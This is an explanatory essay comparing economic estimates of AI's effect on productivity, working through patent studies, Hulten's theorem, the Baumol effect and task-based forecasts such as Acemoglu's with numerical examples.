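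Damioli, Van Roy and Vertesy (2021), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Labor Productivity*, followed 5,257 companies worldwide that had filed at least one AI patent between 2000 and 2016. They controlled for each company's other patents and still found that AI patents raised its labor productivity. The effect was concentrated in small and medium-sized companies and in services. Parteka and Kordalska compared whole countries, first in the OECD and then in a larger group, and found that AI contributed negligibly to productivity growth. *AI news shocks and the macroeconomy* (2025), which uses the text of about four decades of British patents, finds that unexpected AI invention raises total factor productivity immediately.

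| Study | What it compares | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damioli and colleagues | Companies with more and fewer AI patents | Labor productivity | Positive, mostly in smaller companies and services |
| Parteka and Kordalska | Countries | Labor productivity growth | Negligible |
| *AI news shocks and the macroeconomy* | The United Kingdom before and after surprises in AI patenting | TFP | Positive at once |

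Every company in the first study has at least one AI patent. This helps the comparison, because the companies resemble each other more than they resemble the average restaurant or farm. Controlling for other patents also deals with part of the computing problem. But it also means the effect applies to a small and unusual part of the economy, since the study has no companies without AI. The effect may also include business that these companies took from competitors. It is concentrated in smaller companies, which the researchers plausibly explain by their ability to reorganize quickly around a new tool. This concentration limits what the effect can mean for a whole country, because large companies produce a disproportionate share of output.

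Parteka and Kordalska's result is compatible with the IMF estimate. In the advanced economies, GDP per hour grew 2.1% a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.1% from 2011 to 2019, according to figures they cite from the Conference Board, an American research group. That slowdown of one percentage point is 14 to 20 times as large as the IMF paper's estimated gain from AI of 0.05 to 0.07 points a year. It also happened while AI patents were multiplying, so a simple chart would make AI appear to reduce productivity. Year effects can remove the part of the slowdown that all countries shared, but not the differences between countries such as Greece and Germany that had nothing to do with AI. Finding such a small gain in these data is close to impossible, and most economists would call it negligible anyway.

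Errors in counting AI patents make a null result even more likely. Random errors pull the coefficient toward zero, so if a third of the variation in a patent count is noise, the estimated effect will be a third too small. Fixed effects tend to make this worse, because they remove the large, well-measured differences between countries and leave the small yearly changes, where noise is a larger share of the variation. A null result from country data is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect, though it is better evidence against a large effect. If AI invention had added half a percentage point a year to growth in the leading countries before 2017, a comparison of this kind would have had a fair chance of finding it.

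The British study examines timing. It is based on the idea that a patent application contains information about future technology, and that the unexpected part of this information, which economists call a news shock, can help show cause and effect. The researchers recognize that companies may file more patents when business is good. Studies of this type usually deal with that by predicting patenting from its past and the state of the economy, and keeping only what the prediction misses. They then track what happens to the economy after each surprise.

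An immediate rise in TFP is a strange result for inventions that companies have only just applied to patent. *Patents, News, and Business Cycles* (Miranda-Agrippino, Hacıoğlu Hoke and Bluwstein, 2020) used American patents of all kinds in a similar way and found no effect on productivity in the short run but a substantial one on its long-run trend, as one would expect. AI might really raise productivity faster, because a company can install new software in its own operations before it has finished the patent application, whereas a new engine needs a factory.

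The rise in TFP may have causes other than better technology. Optimism about AI could lead companies to work their existing staff and equipment harder. TFP would then appear to rise, because standard statistics record how many machines a company has but not how heavily it uses them. Or the method may not have fully removed the business cycle, in which case the "surprises" partly reflect good years. The later path of TFP would help to distinguish these explanations, since a gain from technology should last, while a gain from busier machines should fade as business returns to normal.

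Even if the immediate gain is real, nobody can convert it directly into a figure like 0.8 to 1.2%, because it is the response to a surprise of a certain size, and most AI invention is not a surprise. A company that files 50 AI patents every year, for example, adds to the stock of technology without producing a news shock.

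## From a past effect to a long-run gain for the whole economy

The long-run maximum of 3.8% is about 3.2 times the higher historical estimate of 1.2% and 4.75 times the lower one of 0.8%. At the pace of 2000 to 2017, AI would take more than half a century to produce a 3.8% gain, so the long-run figure probably includes something the historical estimates don't. That could be more invention, more time for inventions to spread, a bigger effect from each invention, or gains that a comparison between industries can't detect.

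Readers cannot tell from the headline figure which assumptions the researchers added, how many years they allowed or what the lower estimates were. Economists have several ways to estimate a long-run effect from a past one, and the IMF researchers may have used any of them or a combination. Each relies on different assumptions, so the meaning of the 3.8% depends on which they used.

### More patents or more time

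The most direct method is to take the 2000–2017 relationship between patents and output and apply it to a larger number of patents. The result depends heavily on the shape of that relationship.

In a regression that uses the logarithm of patents, every doubling of the stock adds about the same percentage to output per worker. Going from 10,000 patents to 20,000 has the same effect as going from 100 to 200, although it takes a hundred times as many inventions. To produce a gain of 3.8%, the stock would have to double 3.1 to 4.7 times as often as it did between 2000 and 2017:

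| Growth of the AI patent stock, 2000 to 2017 (hypothetical) | Growth needed for 3.8% if the historical effect was 1.2% | Growth needed if it was 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9-fold | 26-fold |
| 3-fold | 31-fold | 171-fold |
| 10-fold | about 1,300-fold | about 48,000-fold |

The faster AI patents grew in the historical period, the less each doubling raised productivity, and the more patents must grow to raise it by 3.8%. The numbers in the bottom row are too large to be a serious forecast.

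If every patent adds the same amount to output instead, the world needs only 3.2 to 4.75 times as many patents as produced the historical effect. WIPO counted nearly 340,000 AI inventions from the 1950s to 2016, most of them recent. Its later figures on generative AI imply about 230,000 AI patents in 2023 alone. At that rate, inventors would file enough for a 3.8% gain in five to seven years. (The two counts use different search methods, so this is a rough comparison.)

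The shape of the curve therefore determines whether the result is a few years or several decades. Historical data can help researchers choose a shape, but only for the range of patent counts in that data. Many industries now have counts far outside that range, so a curve that fits well up to 2017 may fit badly afterwards.

The 3.8% could also be the eventual effect of inventions that already existed in 2017. If only 21 to 32% of their gains had appeared by then, the rest would bring the total to 3.8% without any new inventions. This is plausible because most deep learning patents of the period date from its last few years, when hardly any factories or hospitals could have been using the inventions.

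Economists often estimate such delays by adding last year's output per worker to the regression:

ln(y_t) = ρ × ln(y_t−1) + b × ln(S_t) + other terms

Here y is output per worker, S is the patent stock and ρ measures how much of last year's level carries over into this year. A permanent 1% rise in S raises output per worker by b percent in the first year. In the second year, ρ × b carries over and is added to a new b. The total gain keeps growing this way toward b / (1 − ρ), the long-run effect. If ρ is 0.75, the long-run effect is four times the first-year effect, which is close to the ratio between the IMF paper's two findings.

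The match may be a coincidence. With ρ at 0.75, about three quarters of the gain arrives within five years, so an estimate covering 17 years would already include most of it. The long-run effect also depends heavily on ρ, ranging from 2.9 times the first-year effect if ρ is 0.65 to 6.7 times if ρ is 0.85. It is often hard to distinguish between those values with much confidence using an 18-year panel.

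The researchers could also have built a model of the economy, used the historical estimate to set the size of AI's effect in each industry, and calculated the effect on the whole economy from there. A model can include new investment, trade, and customers who benefit from other industries' inventions. In many such models, "the long run" is the state the economy settles into once capital has stopped adjusting.

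### Results below the maximum

An upper estimate like 3.8% often comes from setting several inputs to favorable values at once. Suppose it assumes that every company that could benefit from AI adopts it. If only 60% do, and those companies are typical, the gain falls to about 2.3%.

Regulation could reduce the gain further. Misch and colleagues considered national and EU rules on AI safety, data privacy and the requirements of particular occupations. They calculated that these rules could together reduce Europe's productivity gains by more than 30% if the rules halved AI exposure in the tasks, occupations and sectors they affect. The halving is an assumption, and milder rules would reduce the gains less. A 30% reduction would lower the gain from 2.3% to 1.6%. Both assumptions together, neither of which is extreme, remove more than half of the maximum gain of 3.8%.

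The estimated gain may depend as much on the country as on the scenario. *AI meets trade* (2026), a working paper from Harvard's Growth Lab, models many countries and industries and varies both how fast countries adopt AI and how capable AI becomes. In its central scenario alone, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person, depending on the country. Over ten years, this amounts to a gain of between 1% and almost 10%. Income per person is not the same as output per worker, but the range is wide enough that a single figure for "the economy" may be of little use to any particular government.

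Cheap access to AI would not necessarily close this gap. Imam and Temple argue that a technology can spread to poorer countries without their productivity catching up. They recommend making AI available and also lowering the cost of learning and implementing it in countries with weaker skills. If the IMF paper's maximum estimate assumes that every country turns AI into output as efficiently as the leaders, it is least realistic for the countries furthest behind.

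### Adding up the gains of industries

An estimate based on whole countries already covers the whole economy. If researchers start from industries, they have to combine the gains, and the standard tool is a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Hulten's theorem holds that a small productivity gain in one industry raises aggregate TFP by that gain multiplied by the industry's sales divided by GDP. With several industries, the effects add up:

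growth in aggregate TFP = sum over industries of (industry sales / GDP) × industry TFP growth

If AI raises TFP by 5% in an industry whose sales equal 10% of GDP, aggregate TFP rises by 0.10 × 5% = 0.5%.

To see why, imagine a country with a GDP of $1,000 billion and a glass industry with sales of $100 billion. After a 5% productivity gain, the industry can make the same glass with about 5% less of every input, including labor, furnaces, sand and gas. That frees about $5 billion worth of resources, or 0.5% of GDP, which other industries can use to produce something else.

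The theorem uses sales because the industry saves on its purchases as well as on its own labor and capital. Sales count the same goods more than once, since the price of a bottle of beer includes the glass, so the weights of all industries add up to more than 100%. In the United States, total sales are somewhat less than twice GDP, so if every industry needed 1% less of all its inputs, aggregate TFP would rise by almost 2%.

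This makes it easy to choose the wrong weight. Suppose the glass industry buys $50 billion of materials and services, so its value added, the part it contributes itself, is the other $50 billion. The $5 billion saving is then 5% of its sales and 10% of its value added, and both are valid measures of the improvement. A researcher who uses the 10% figure must weight it by the industry's value added, which is 5% of GDP, to get the correct 0.5%. Weighting it by sales instead gives 1.0%, twice the true effect.

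Hulten's theorem is exact only if the gains are small, prices reflect production costs, and workers and capital are worth as much in one industry as in another. If a company with little competition cuts its costs but keeps its prices high, it produces no more than before and its customers gain nothing. The freed resources may still be useful elsewhere, but the total gain can then be larger or smaller than the theorem implies.

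### From TFP to output per worker

The 0.5% in the example is a gain in TFP. Once capital has grown in step with output, the gain in output per worker is the TFP gain divided by 1 − α, which is labor's share of national income. With a labor share of 0.6:

0.5% / 0.6 = 0.83%

Of the 0.83% gain in labor productivity, 0.5 points come from total factor productivity (TFP). The other 0.33 points come from capital per worker, which also rises by 0.83% and has a share of 0.4. Capital can take many years to adjust because companies replace buildings and heavy equipment slowly.

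This last step, dividing by 0.6, is wrong for an effect already measured in output per worker, like the IMF paper's 0.8–1.2%. If AI led a parcel company to buy sorting machines in 2010, those machines had already raised the company's output per worker by 2017, so the estimate normally includes their effect. Dividing by 0.6 would count that effect twice, raising the estimate to 1.3–2.0% and the long-run figure from 3.8% to 6.3%.

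A conversion would be correct only if the regression held equipment per worker constant. The upper figure of 1.2% would then become 2.0%, and AI's effect would have to grow 1.9-fold instead of 3.2-fold to reach 3.8%. For the lower figure, it would have to grow 2.9-fold instead of 4.75-fold. Readers therefore need to know which controls the regression included to judge how ambitious the 3.8% estimate is.

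### Suppliers, trade and workers who change jobs

Hulten's theorem already accounts for the links between suppliers and buyers, as long as its conditions hold. For example, cheaper glass lowers the cost of bottled drinks, but the weight for glass already includes that effect, so adding a separate gain for cheaper drinks would count it twice. The links still matter for estimates that start from industries' own value added, or from a regression that uses buyers as the comparison group.

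The effect of these links also depends on borders. According to *AI meets trade*, a country that is slow to adopt AI can still gain from cheaper imports made with it. The Polish bottler with a German inspection camera is in this position. But in the same model, such a country needs strong adoption of its own to stay competitive, especially in the industries most exposed to AI. A translation agency that doesn't use AI may save money on imported software but still lose its clients to a foreign agency that does.

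The model also measures how knowledge from leading countries helps others adopt AI. A study of each country's own patents would miss both this benefit and the cheaper imports, so including them is one legitimate reason a long-run estimate could exceed a historical one.

When AI lets an insurer handle its claims with fewer people, the effect on aggregate productivity depends partly on what the workers it no longer needs do next. Suppose 1% of a country's workers move from jobs in which each produces $100,000 of output a year to jobs in which each produces $60,000. If average output per worker is $120,000, the move lowers the average by $400, or 0.33%, which would offset almost a tenth of a 3.8% gain. Moves in the other direction would increase the gain by the same amount.

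If the displaced workers find no new job, output per worker can rise without the economy producing more, because the unemployed are no longer counted as workers. A labor productivity estimate alone doesn't show whether production has increased. Georgieva writes that AI has had no apparent effect on the job market so far, although employers' demand in the Asia-Pacific region has fallen by about 10% in the occupations most exposed to AI. Large moves between industries may not have started yet.

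### The Baumol effect

The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take a growing share of spending. Playing a string quartet takes four people as long as it did in Beethoven's time, but their pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying concerts anyway, more of their money goes to an industry whose productivity doesn't improve. Aggregate growth then slows, even if the fast industries keep improving at the same rate.

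AI could have this effect if it makes office work much cheaper and leaves care, construction and repairs almost unchanged. The size of the effect depends on how readily people buy more of whatever has become cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of the two quantities rises when their relative price changes by 1%. In the following example, AI raises productivity in one half of the economy and not in the other, and workers can move freely between them:

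| Productivity gain in half of the economy | Total gain, elasticity 0 (people buy both in fixed proportions) | Total gain, elasticity 1 (spending shares stay the same) | Total gain, elasticity 2 (spending shifts to what is cheaper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| 900% | 82% | 216% | 450% |

Hulten's theorem, with a weight of one half, gives a gain of 5% for the first row, and all three results are close to that. For a tenfold rise in productivity, the overall gain ranges from 82% to 450%. With fixed proportions, even an infinite improvement in one half of the economy could only double overall productivity, because the other half would still need as much labor per unit as before.

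For a gain as small as 3.8%, the Baumol effect hardly matters if AI helps a large part of the economy. If the entire gain came from industries with half of all spending, their productivity would have to rise by 7.7% at an elasticity of 1 and by 7.9% at an elasticity of 0. The effect matters much more if the benefits are concentrated. For industries with 5% of spending, the required increases would be 111% and 273%, respectively.

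In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) studied the question using a model of many industries. They found the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in activities with many manual tasks. Such uneven gains could produce a Baumol effect, but the economists found that this effect stays small if either demand shifts easily enough between industries or workers and capital can move freely.

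The most pessimistic column of the table shows why it matters whether workers can change industries. It covers the case where people insist on consuming the output of both halves of the economy in fixed proportions. If AI doubles productivity in one half and workers can move, a third of the workers in that half leave for the other, and total output rises by 33%. If nobody can move, the improved half produces twice as much, but no one wants the extra, so the useful total doesn't rise. In a presentation of their earlier work, *Assessing the macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the same economists asked whether there would be demand for the extra output of industries like legal services. If there isn't, the benefit depends on whether lawyers can move to other occupations, and retraining a lawyer as a nurse takes years. The Baumol effect is therefore likely to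 be larger in the first decade than in the long run.

Demand could limit AI in another way if automation went much further than a 3.8% gain implies. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in the Bank for International Settlements working paper *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that very large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment. Consumers would then buy a smaller share, and a shrinking consumer market could reduce the returns that fund further AI innovation. This argument applies more to forecasts of explosive growth than to the IMF paper.

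### Whether the relationship from 2000 to 2017 still holds

All of these methods rely to some extent on the effects AI patents had before 2018. If AI has changed so much that the old relationship no longer applies, the 3.8% could be far too low or too high, even if the researchers added up the industry results carefully.

The best reason to expect larger effects now is how much work AI can do by itself. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects, and evaluators judge whether the results are at least as good as a human professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, with two other leading models at about 21%. None of the narrow systems in the historical data resembles one that can complete two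 fifths of a varied set of professional projects.

The economic effect of such progress may be very uneven. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, an AI attempt costs $50, and checking it costs the client $200. The client tries AI first and hires the freelancer if it fails:

| AI success rate | Average cost per project (invented prices) |
|---|---|
| No AI | $1,000 |
| 2.5% | $1,225 |
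| 21% | $1,040 |
| 41.3% | $837 |

At the first two success rates, using AI loses money. The client starts to save once the rate passes 25%, and at 41.3% the saving is 16%. A regression on data from before that point would show no productivity gain from better AI and would predict poorly what happened next. But the saving is still far below the success rate, because the client pays for the failures and for checking everything. The index rose 16.5-fold, and we shouldn't expect productivity gains to have grown nearly as much.

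AI also does research now. AI systems design and run experiments in machine learning and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This could make AI what Baily and colleagues call an invention in the method of invention. By producing more inventions, AI could raise the 3.8% even if the relationship between patents and output stayed the same. If AI patents tripled between 2000 and 2017, they doubled about every 11 years. If they doubled every two years instead, the logarithmic relationship would produce a 3.8% gain in 10 to 15 years. That assumes the extra inventions are as useful as the old ones, but large numbers of easily produced patents might be less useful.

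Fan and Nguyen put the labor cost of the time that AI already saves at $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP. This is close to the IMF paper's long-run maximum of 3.8%, but it measures the value of hours saved, which becomes output only if people use those hours for work that is worth as much. If they use half of the time this way and spend the rest on longer breaks or less urgent tasks, the gain in output is about 1.7% of GDP. Even that would exceed the estimated effect of AI invention between 2000 and 2017, which suggests that the old relationship understates what AI can do now.

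Skeptics of large gains point out that organizational bottlenecks and tasks that require someone to be physically present can limit the gains, even if the most advanced models improve quickly. For example, a bank with a model that can assess a loan in seconds may still wait three weeks for a committee to approve it. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) write in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* that firms have to train workers and reorganize production before they benefit.

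Companies' slowness to reorganize is a weaker objection to the IMF estimate than it first appears, because the historical relationship already reflects how slow they were between 2000 and 2017. The objection lowers the estimate only if organizations hold AI back more now than they did then, which may be true. A factory could install an inspection camera without changing much else, but an agent that drafts contracts, answers clients and sends invoices affects several departments and raises the question of who is responsible for its mistakes. If AI improves faster than companies can reorganize, the gap between what it can do and what it contributes to productivity will grow.

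Physical work is a more lasting limit. The Remote Labor Index contains only projects that a freelancer can complete on a computer, so even an AI that scored 100% would do little to raise a roofer's productivity. By the IMF estimates that Georgieva cites, around 40% of jobs in advanced economies and 60% worldwide are not exposed to AI. But many of the AI inventions of 2000 to 2017 were for machines and vehicles. The historical estimate therefore reflects a different mix of industries from the knowledge-intensive services in which the OECD economists expect the largest gains today. Applying it to a law firm means assuming that language models affect productivity there in the same way that cameras affected it in factories.

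The old relationship probably understates how much one important AI invention can now add to output, because a single general-purpose model has so many uses. It may not understate the gain per patent, which is what a regression measures, because companies also file far more low-value patents than they used to.

Researchers can partly test whether the relationship between AI patents and output per worker holds when the technology changes. They can estimate the effect of AI patents for 2000 to 2008, use it to predict output per worker from 2009 to 2017, and compare the prediction with what happened. Deep learning took over much of the field in the second period, which was a smaller version of the change since 2017. If the early estimate predicts the later years well, the relationship held through one major change in technology and is more likely to hold through another. If the effect per patent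 doubled or halved between the two periods, the historical data give little reason to prefer 3.8% to a figure twice or half as large.

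## How estimates built from tasks compare

Economists can also estimate AI's effect on productivity from tasks instead of patents. They list tasks such as drafting contracts, checking invoices and laying bricks, judge how many of them AI can help with, and multiply by the saving on each. Most forecasts that compete with the 3.8% use this method. They rely on judgments about each input rather than on how AI affected output before 2018, and reasonable people's judgments lead to answers that differ tenfold.

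### The task-based formula

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published the best-known version in 2024:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labor cost × labor's share of cost

The first term is the share of GDP that comes from exposed tasks, which are those AI can do or assist with. The second term keeps only the tasks where the benefits of using AI exceed the costs. The third is the percentage by which AI cuts the labor cost of such a task. The last term accounts for costs other than labor. For example, a hospital scan requires a scanner as well as a radiologist, so AI that saves a quarter of the radiologist's time cuts the total cost of the scan by less than a quarter. The calculation applies Hulten's theorem to tasks instead of industries.

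In the same year, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own inputs into Acemoglu's formula. An online calculator, MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists both sets:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labor cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
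| Labor's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Take $1,000 of GDP. With Acemoglu's inputs, $200 of it comes from exposed tasks and $46 from tasks worth automating. Labor accounts for about $24.60 of that, and AI saves 27% of the labor cost, or $6.64. With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, the amounts are $600, $300, $171 and finally $68.40. (Some papers quote 0.71% for Acemoglu's estimate, but the four inputs in the table multiply to 0.66%.)

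Aghion and Bunel's estimate is higher than Acemoglu's because they are more optimistic about every input, and the differences multiply. If Acemoglu had used their figure for exposure and kept his other inputs, his answer would have been 2.0%. Changing only the share worth automating would have given 1.4%, and changing only the saving would have given 1.0%. The labor share hardly matters. Multiplying the inputs also makes the formula very sensitive to errors. If three inputs are each too low by a factor of 1.5, which is easy to imagine, the result is too low by a factor of 3.4.

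### Where the inputs come from

Acemoglu's exposure figure uses a version of ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged which tasks in American occupations a language model could speed up. As Misch and colleagues explain, Acemoglu weighted the occupations by their total wages, so a task counts for more if employers spend more on it.

Aghion and Bunel's 60% is harder to accept as a share of tasks. It equals the IMF's figure for the share of jobs in advanced economies that are exposed to AI, but a job can be exposed when AI can help with only part of it. If 60% of jobs are exposed and AI can help with half the work in each, 30% of tasks are exposed. But the ratings behind Acemoglu's 20% date from 2023, and the best AI agents now complete about two fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so an estimate made today would probably start above 20%.

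The 23% for tasks worth automating comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, the kind of AI used in the camera that inspects bottles. They compared the cost of building and running a vision system with the wages it would save, and found that most systems would not pay for themselves at a single company. But if specialized suppliers spread the cost over many customers, the share worth automating in the United States could reach about 80%. Companies now buy language models in a similar way, since one developer trains a model and sells access to everybody, so the 23% is probably the most outdated of the four inputs. Replacing it with 80% raises Acemoglu's estimate from 0.66% to 2.3%.

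Acemoglu estimated the saving by averaging the results of experiments. Most of these studies give AI to one randomly chosen group of workers and not to another, which makes them good evidence of cause and effect. Their results vary widely, and Misch and colleagues cite gains from 14% for low-skilled taxi drivers to over 50% for software engineers. Researchers also tend to choose tasks that suit AI, so an average of their results may be too high for exposed tasks in general.

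The formula also has a less obvious weakness in the opposite direction, because it multiplies averages. If AI saves 50% on half of the exposed tasks and 4% on the other half, the average saving is 27%. But companies would automate the tasks with the 50% saving first. If only 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating, all of them would come from that half, and the total gain would be 1.2% instead of 0.66%. How much this matters depends on whether the experiments already cover mainly the tasks that companies would choose.

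Data on actual use offer a rough check on Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% over a decade, without separate estimates of the formula's inputs. Fan and Nguyen's indicative figure for the time AI now saves, which is in principle the same quantity that the formula calculates, is 3.4% of GDP, about five times as large. About four fifths of the saved time would have to produce nothing to bring that figure down to 0.66%. Acemoglu's estimate covers the United States, while Fan and Nguyen's covers many countries and extrapolates heavily from the users of one company's models. Even so, the comparison makes 0.66% look too low.

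### How long the gain takes

The formula gives the total gain once companies have automated every task worth automating. None of its four inputs involves time, so the researcher decides how many years that will take.

Acemoglu spreads the productivity gain from AI over ten years. Misch and colleagues use the same formula but spread the gain over five, for two reasons. They hold AI's abilities and the share of tasks worth automating constant, which is hard to defend over a decade, and they think larger transformations, which the formula omits, could begin after five years. Halving the period doubles the annual gain without changing the total. Acemoglu's total of 0.66% is 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years and 0.13 over five.

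Economists can account for time by modeling adoption. The central scenario of *AI meets trade* assumes that AI spreads at about the pace of earlier digital technologies, such as computers and the internet. This gives the ten-year horizon a basis in historical comparison, much like using old patents to predict the effect of new ones. But AI could spread faster because most companies already have the computers and internet connections it needs.

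### Estimates for industries and countries

*Miracle or Myth*, by OECD economists, added likely future adoption and the links between industries to the task-based approach. Its range of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year is well above Acemoglu's estimate. In their 2026 article, Filippucci and colleagues made separate projections for 65 American industries and combined them in a model of the whole economy. They found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, 1.5 times the top of the earlier range. Both this figure and the IMF paper's 3.8% are maximums.

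Results for the United States don't carry over to other rich countries. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, another OECD working paper, estimates the gain in labor productivity at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. These countries specialize in finance and computer services, where AI can help with much of the work, and their companies adopt it widely. In several other G7 countries, the gain is up to 50% smaller.

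In an IMF study of Europe, Misch and colleagues first applied Acemoglu's inputs to 31 European economies. Europe's mix of industries raised the estimated gain slightly, to almost 0.8%. They then lowered the share of tasks worth automating from 23% to 18%, because European wages are lower than American ones, so automation saves less money. Finally, they used a more optimistic measure of what AI can do, which raised the estimate to 1.1%.

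That result, which the IMF usually rounds to 1%, comes from the researchers' preferred scenario out of 44. Norway gains 5.1% over five years in one scenario and almost nothing in the most cautious ones. The middle half of the scenarios runs from 0.8 to 2.95% for Luxembourg and from about 0.3 to 0.7% for Romania. Wages and industries explain most of the difference between countries. Luxembourg has many well-paid people in finance, so AI can do more of the work there and employers save more by using it.

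Cheaper AI would also raise the European estimate. If the share worth automating grew by the same proportion as an increase from 23% to 80%, the 1.1% would become about 3.8%. The match with the IMF patent paper's maximum is a coincidence, and the European figure measures TFP, not labor productivity. Still, changing one debatable input is enough to close the gap between the two headline estimates.

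Cerutti and colleagues estimated AI's effect on the world economy with a model in which the effect on each country depends on its industries, its readiness to use AI, and its access to data and technology. According to *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy*, AI raises global GDP in the model by close to 4% over ten years if TFP grows quickly. This figure is a gain in total output in an optimistic scenario, while the 3.8% is a gain in labor productivity. Better preparation and access would help poorer countries, but Cerutti and colleagues doubt that these improvements would fully close the gap with rich countries.

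*AI meets trade* measures real income per person, which can differ from labor productivity when prices change. For example, AI might let translators in a country that exports translations produce 20% more, but translators abroad use AI too, and the world price falls by a sixth. The country would earn the same from its exports as before and could buy no more imports, even though its translators had become more productive. The countries that buy the translations would become richer without any change in their own productivity. The model holds the share of people with jobs constant, so changes in import and export prices account for the difference between its income figures and labor productivity.

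### Scenarios to 2030

The widest range of results comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. They set out three scenarios for the United States and attach no probabilities to them:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
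| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Reduction in cost where AI does the work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Gain in TFP by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Gain in GDP by 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |

The modest scenario has nearly the same inputs and TFP gain as Acemoglu's estimate, but the gain comes by 2030. The extreme scenario and Aghion and Bunel's estimate both have 30% of tasks done with AI. The scenario's TFP gain is about twice as large, mostly because AI saves more on each task.

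GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP in all three scenarios. Under the rule of thumb for capital deepening, with a labor share of 60%, it would rise by about 1.7 times as much as TFP. The results probably differ because the rule assumes capital grows in step with output. When AI takes over tasks from people, companies need more servers and other equipment per dollar of output, so capital grows faster than output. In the extreme scenario, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

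If AI mainly replaces labor with equipment, as in these scenarios, the IMF patent paper's 3.8% gain in labor productivity could correspond to a TFP gain of only about 1.5%, instead of the 2.5% that the rule of thumb gives. Economists would need to know how much of the 3.8% comes from automation to choose between the two figures.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much it will save. The median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario. The survey is evidence about public expectations, not the economy, but it shows that the typical American expects far more from AI by 2030 than Acemoglu did for a decade.

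### Software engineering as a test case

*The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) considers only one channel, software engineering. Programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work, so economists have to guess less about adoption and savings than they do for lawyers or nurses.

In programming, the estimated gain depends on what counts as output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If programmers work the same hours as before, the labor cost of a given amount of code falls by 64%, and that of a release by 23%. If programmers' pay equals 1% of GDP, a round number for illustration, the gain to the economy is 0.64% if code is the output and 0.23% if releases are.

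The lower figure is the better measure, since customers use released software, not code. Much of the time AI saves on writing code apparently goes into reviewing and testing that code, or into writing code that nobody releases. Many of the savings in task-based estimates come from experiments that measure how fast people finish a single task, which can miss this extra work.

### The estimates side by side

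The table below compounds annual rates into ten-year totals. The total is blank where the researchers used a shorter period or didn't specify one, because extending their results would require assumptions they didn't make.

| Estimate | What it measures | Published figure | Total over ten years | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF patent paper | Labor productivity | Up to 3.8% in the long run | | Not specified |
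| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.66% over ten years | 0.66% | United States |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 6.8% over ten years | 6.8% | United States |
| *Miracle or Myth* | TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year | 2.5 to 6.2% | United States |
| *Miracle or Myth* | Labor productivity | 0.4 to 0.9 points a year | 4.1 to 9.4% | United States |
| *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* | Labor productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | 4.1 to 13.8% | Highly exposed countries, such as the United States and United Kingdom |
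| Filippucci and colleagues | TFP | Up to 0.9 points a year | Up to 9.4% | United States |
| Misch and colleagues | TFP | About 1.1% over five years | | 31 European countries |
| *AI meets trade* | Real income per person | 0.1 to 0.95 points a year | 1.0 to 9.9% | OECD and G20 countries |
| Cerutti and colleagues | GDP | Close to 4% over ten years, optimistic scenario | Close to 4% | World |
| Georgieva | GDP | About 0.5 points a year | About 5.1% | World |
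| Korinek and colleagues | GDP | 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% by 2030 | | United States |

The OECD's labor productivity estimates are the easiest to compare with the IMF patent paper's 3.8%, because they measure the same thing. The 3.8% is a maximum, and it is slightly below the bottom of the OECD's ten-year ranges. Comparing maximums is fairer, and 3.8% is less than half of the OECD's 9.4%. If the IMF paper's long run is longer than a decade, the gap in annual growth is wider than these totals suggest.

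Compared with the TFP estimates, the 3.8% is in the lower part of the range. Multiplying by 1.5 to allow for capital deepening turns Acemoglu's estimate into a labor productivity gain of about 1%, and Aghion and Bunel's into about 10%. The patent paper's estimate is therefore far higher than Acemoglu's but far lower than most of the later American estimates. Geography may explain part of the difference, because an average that includes countries with few exposed industries would be lower than a figure for the United States, even if the researchers agreed about everything else.

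Comparing Georgieva's figure for total output with the 3.8% for labor productivity requires an assumption about employment. If employment doesn't change, a 5.1% gain in output is also a 5.1% gain in output per worker. If AI reduced employment by 2%, the same output gain would raise output per worker by 7.2%. If employment rose by 2%, output per worker would rise by only 3%.

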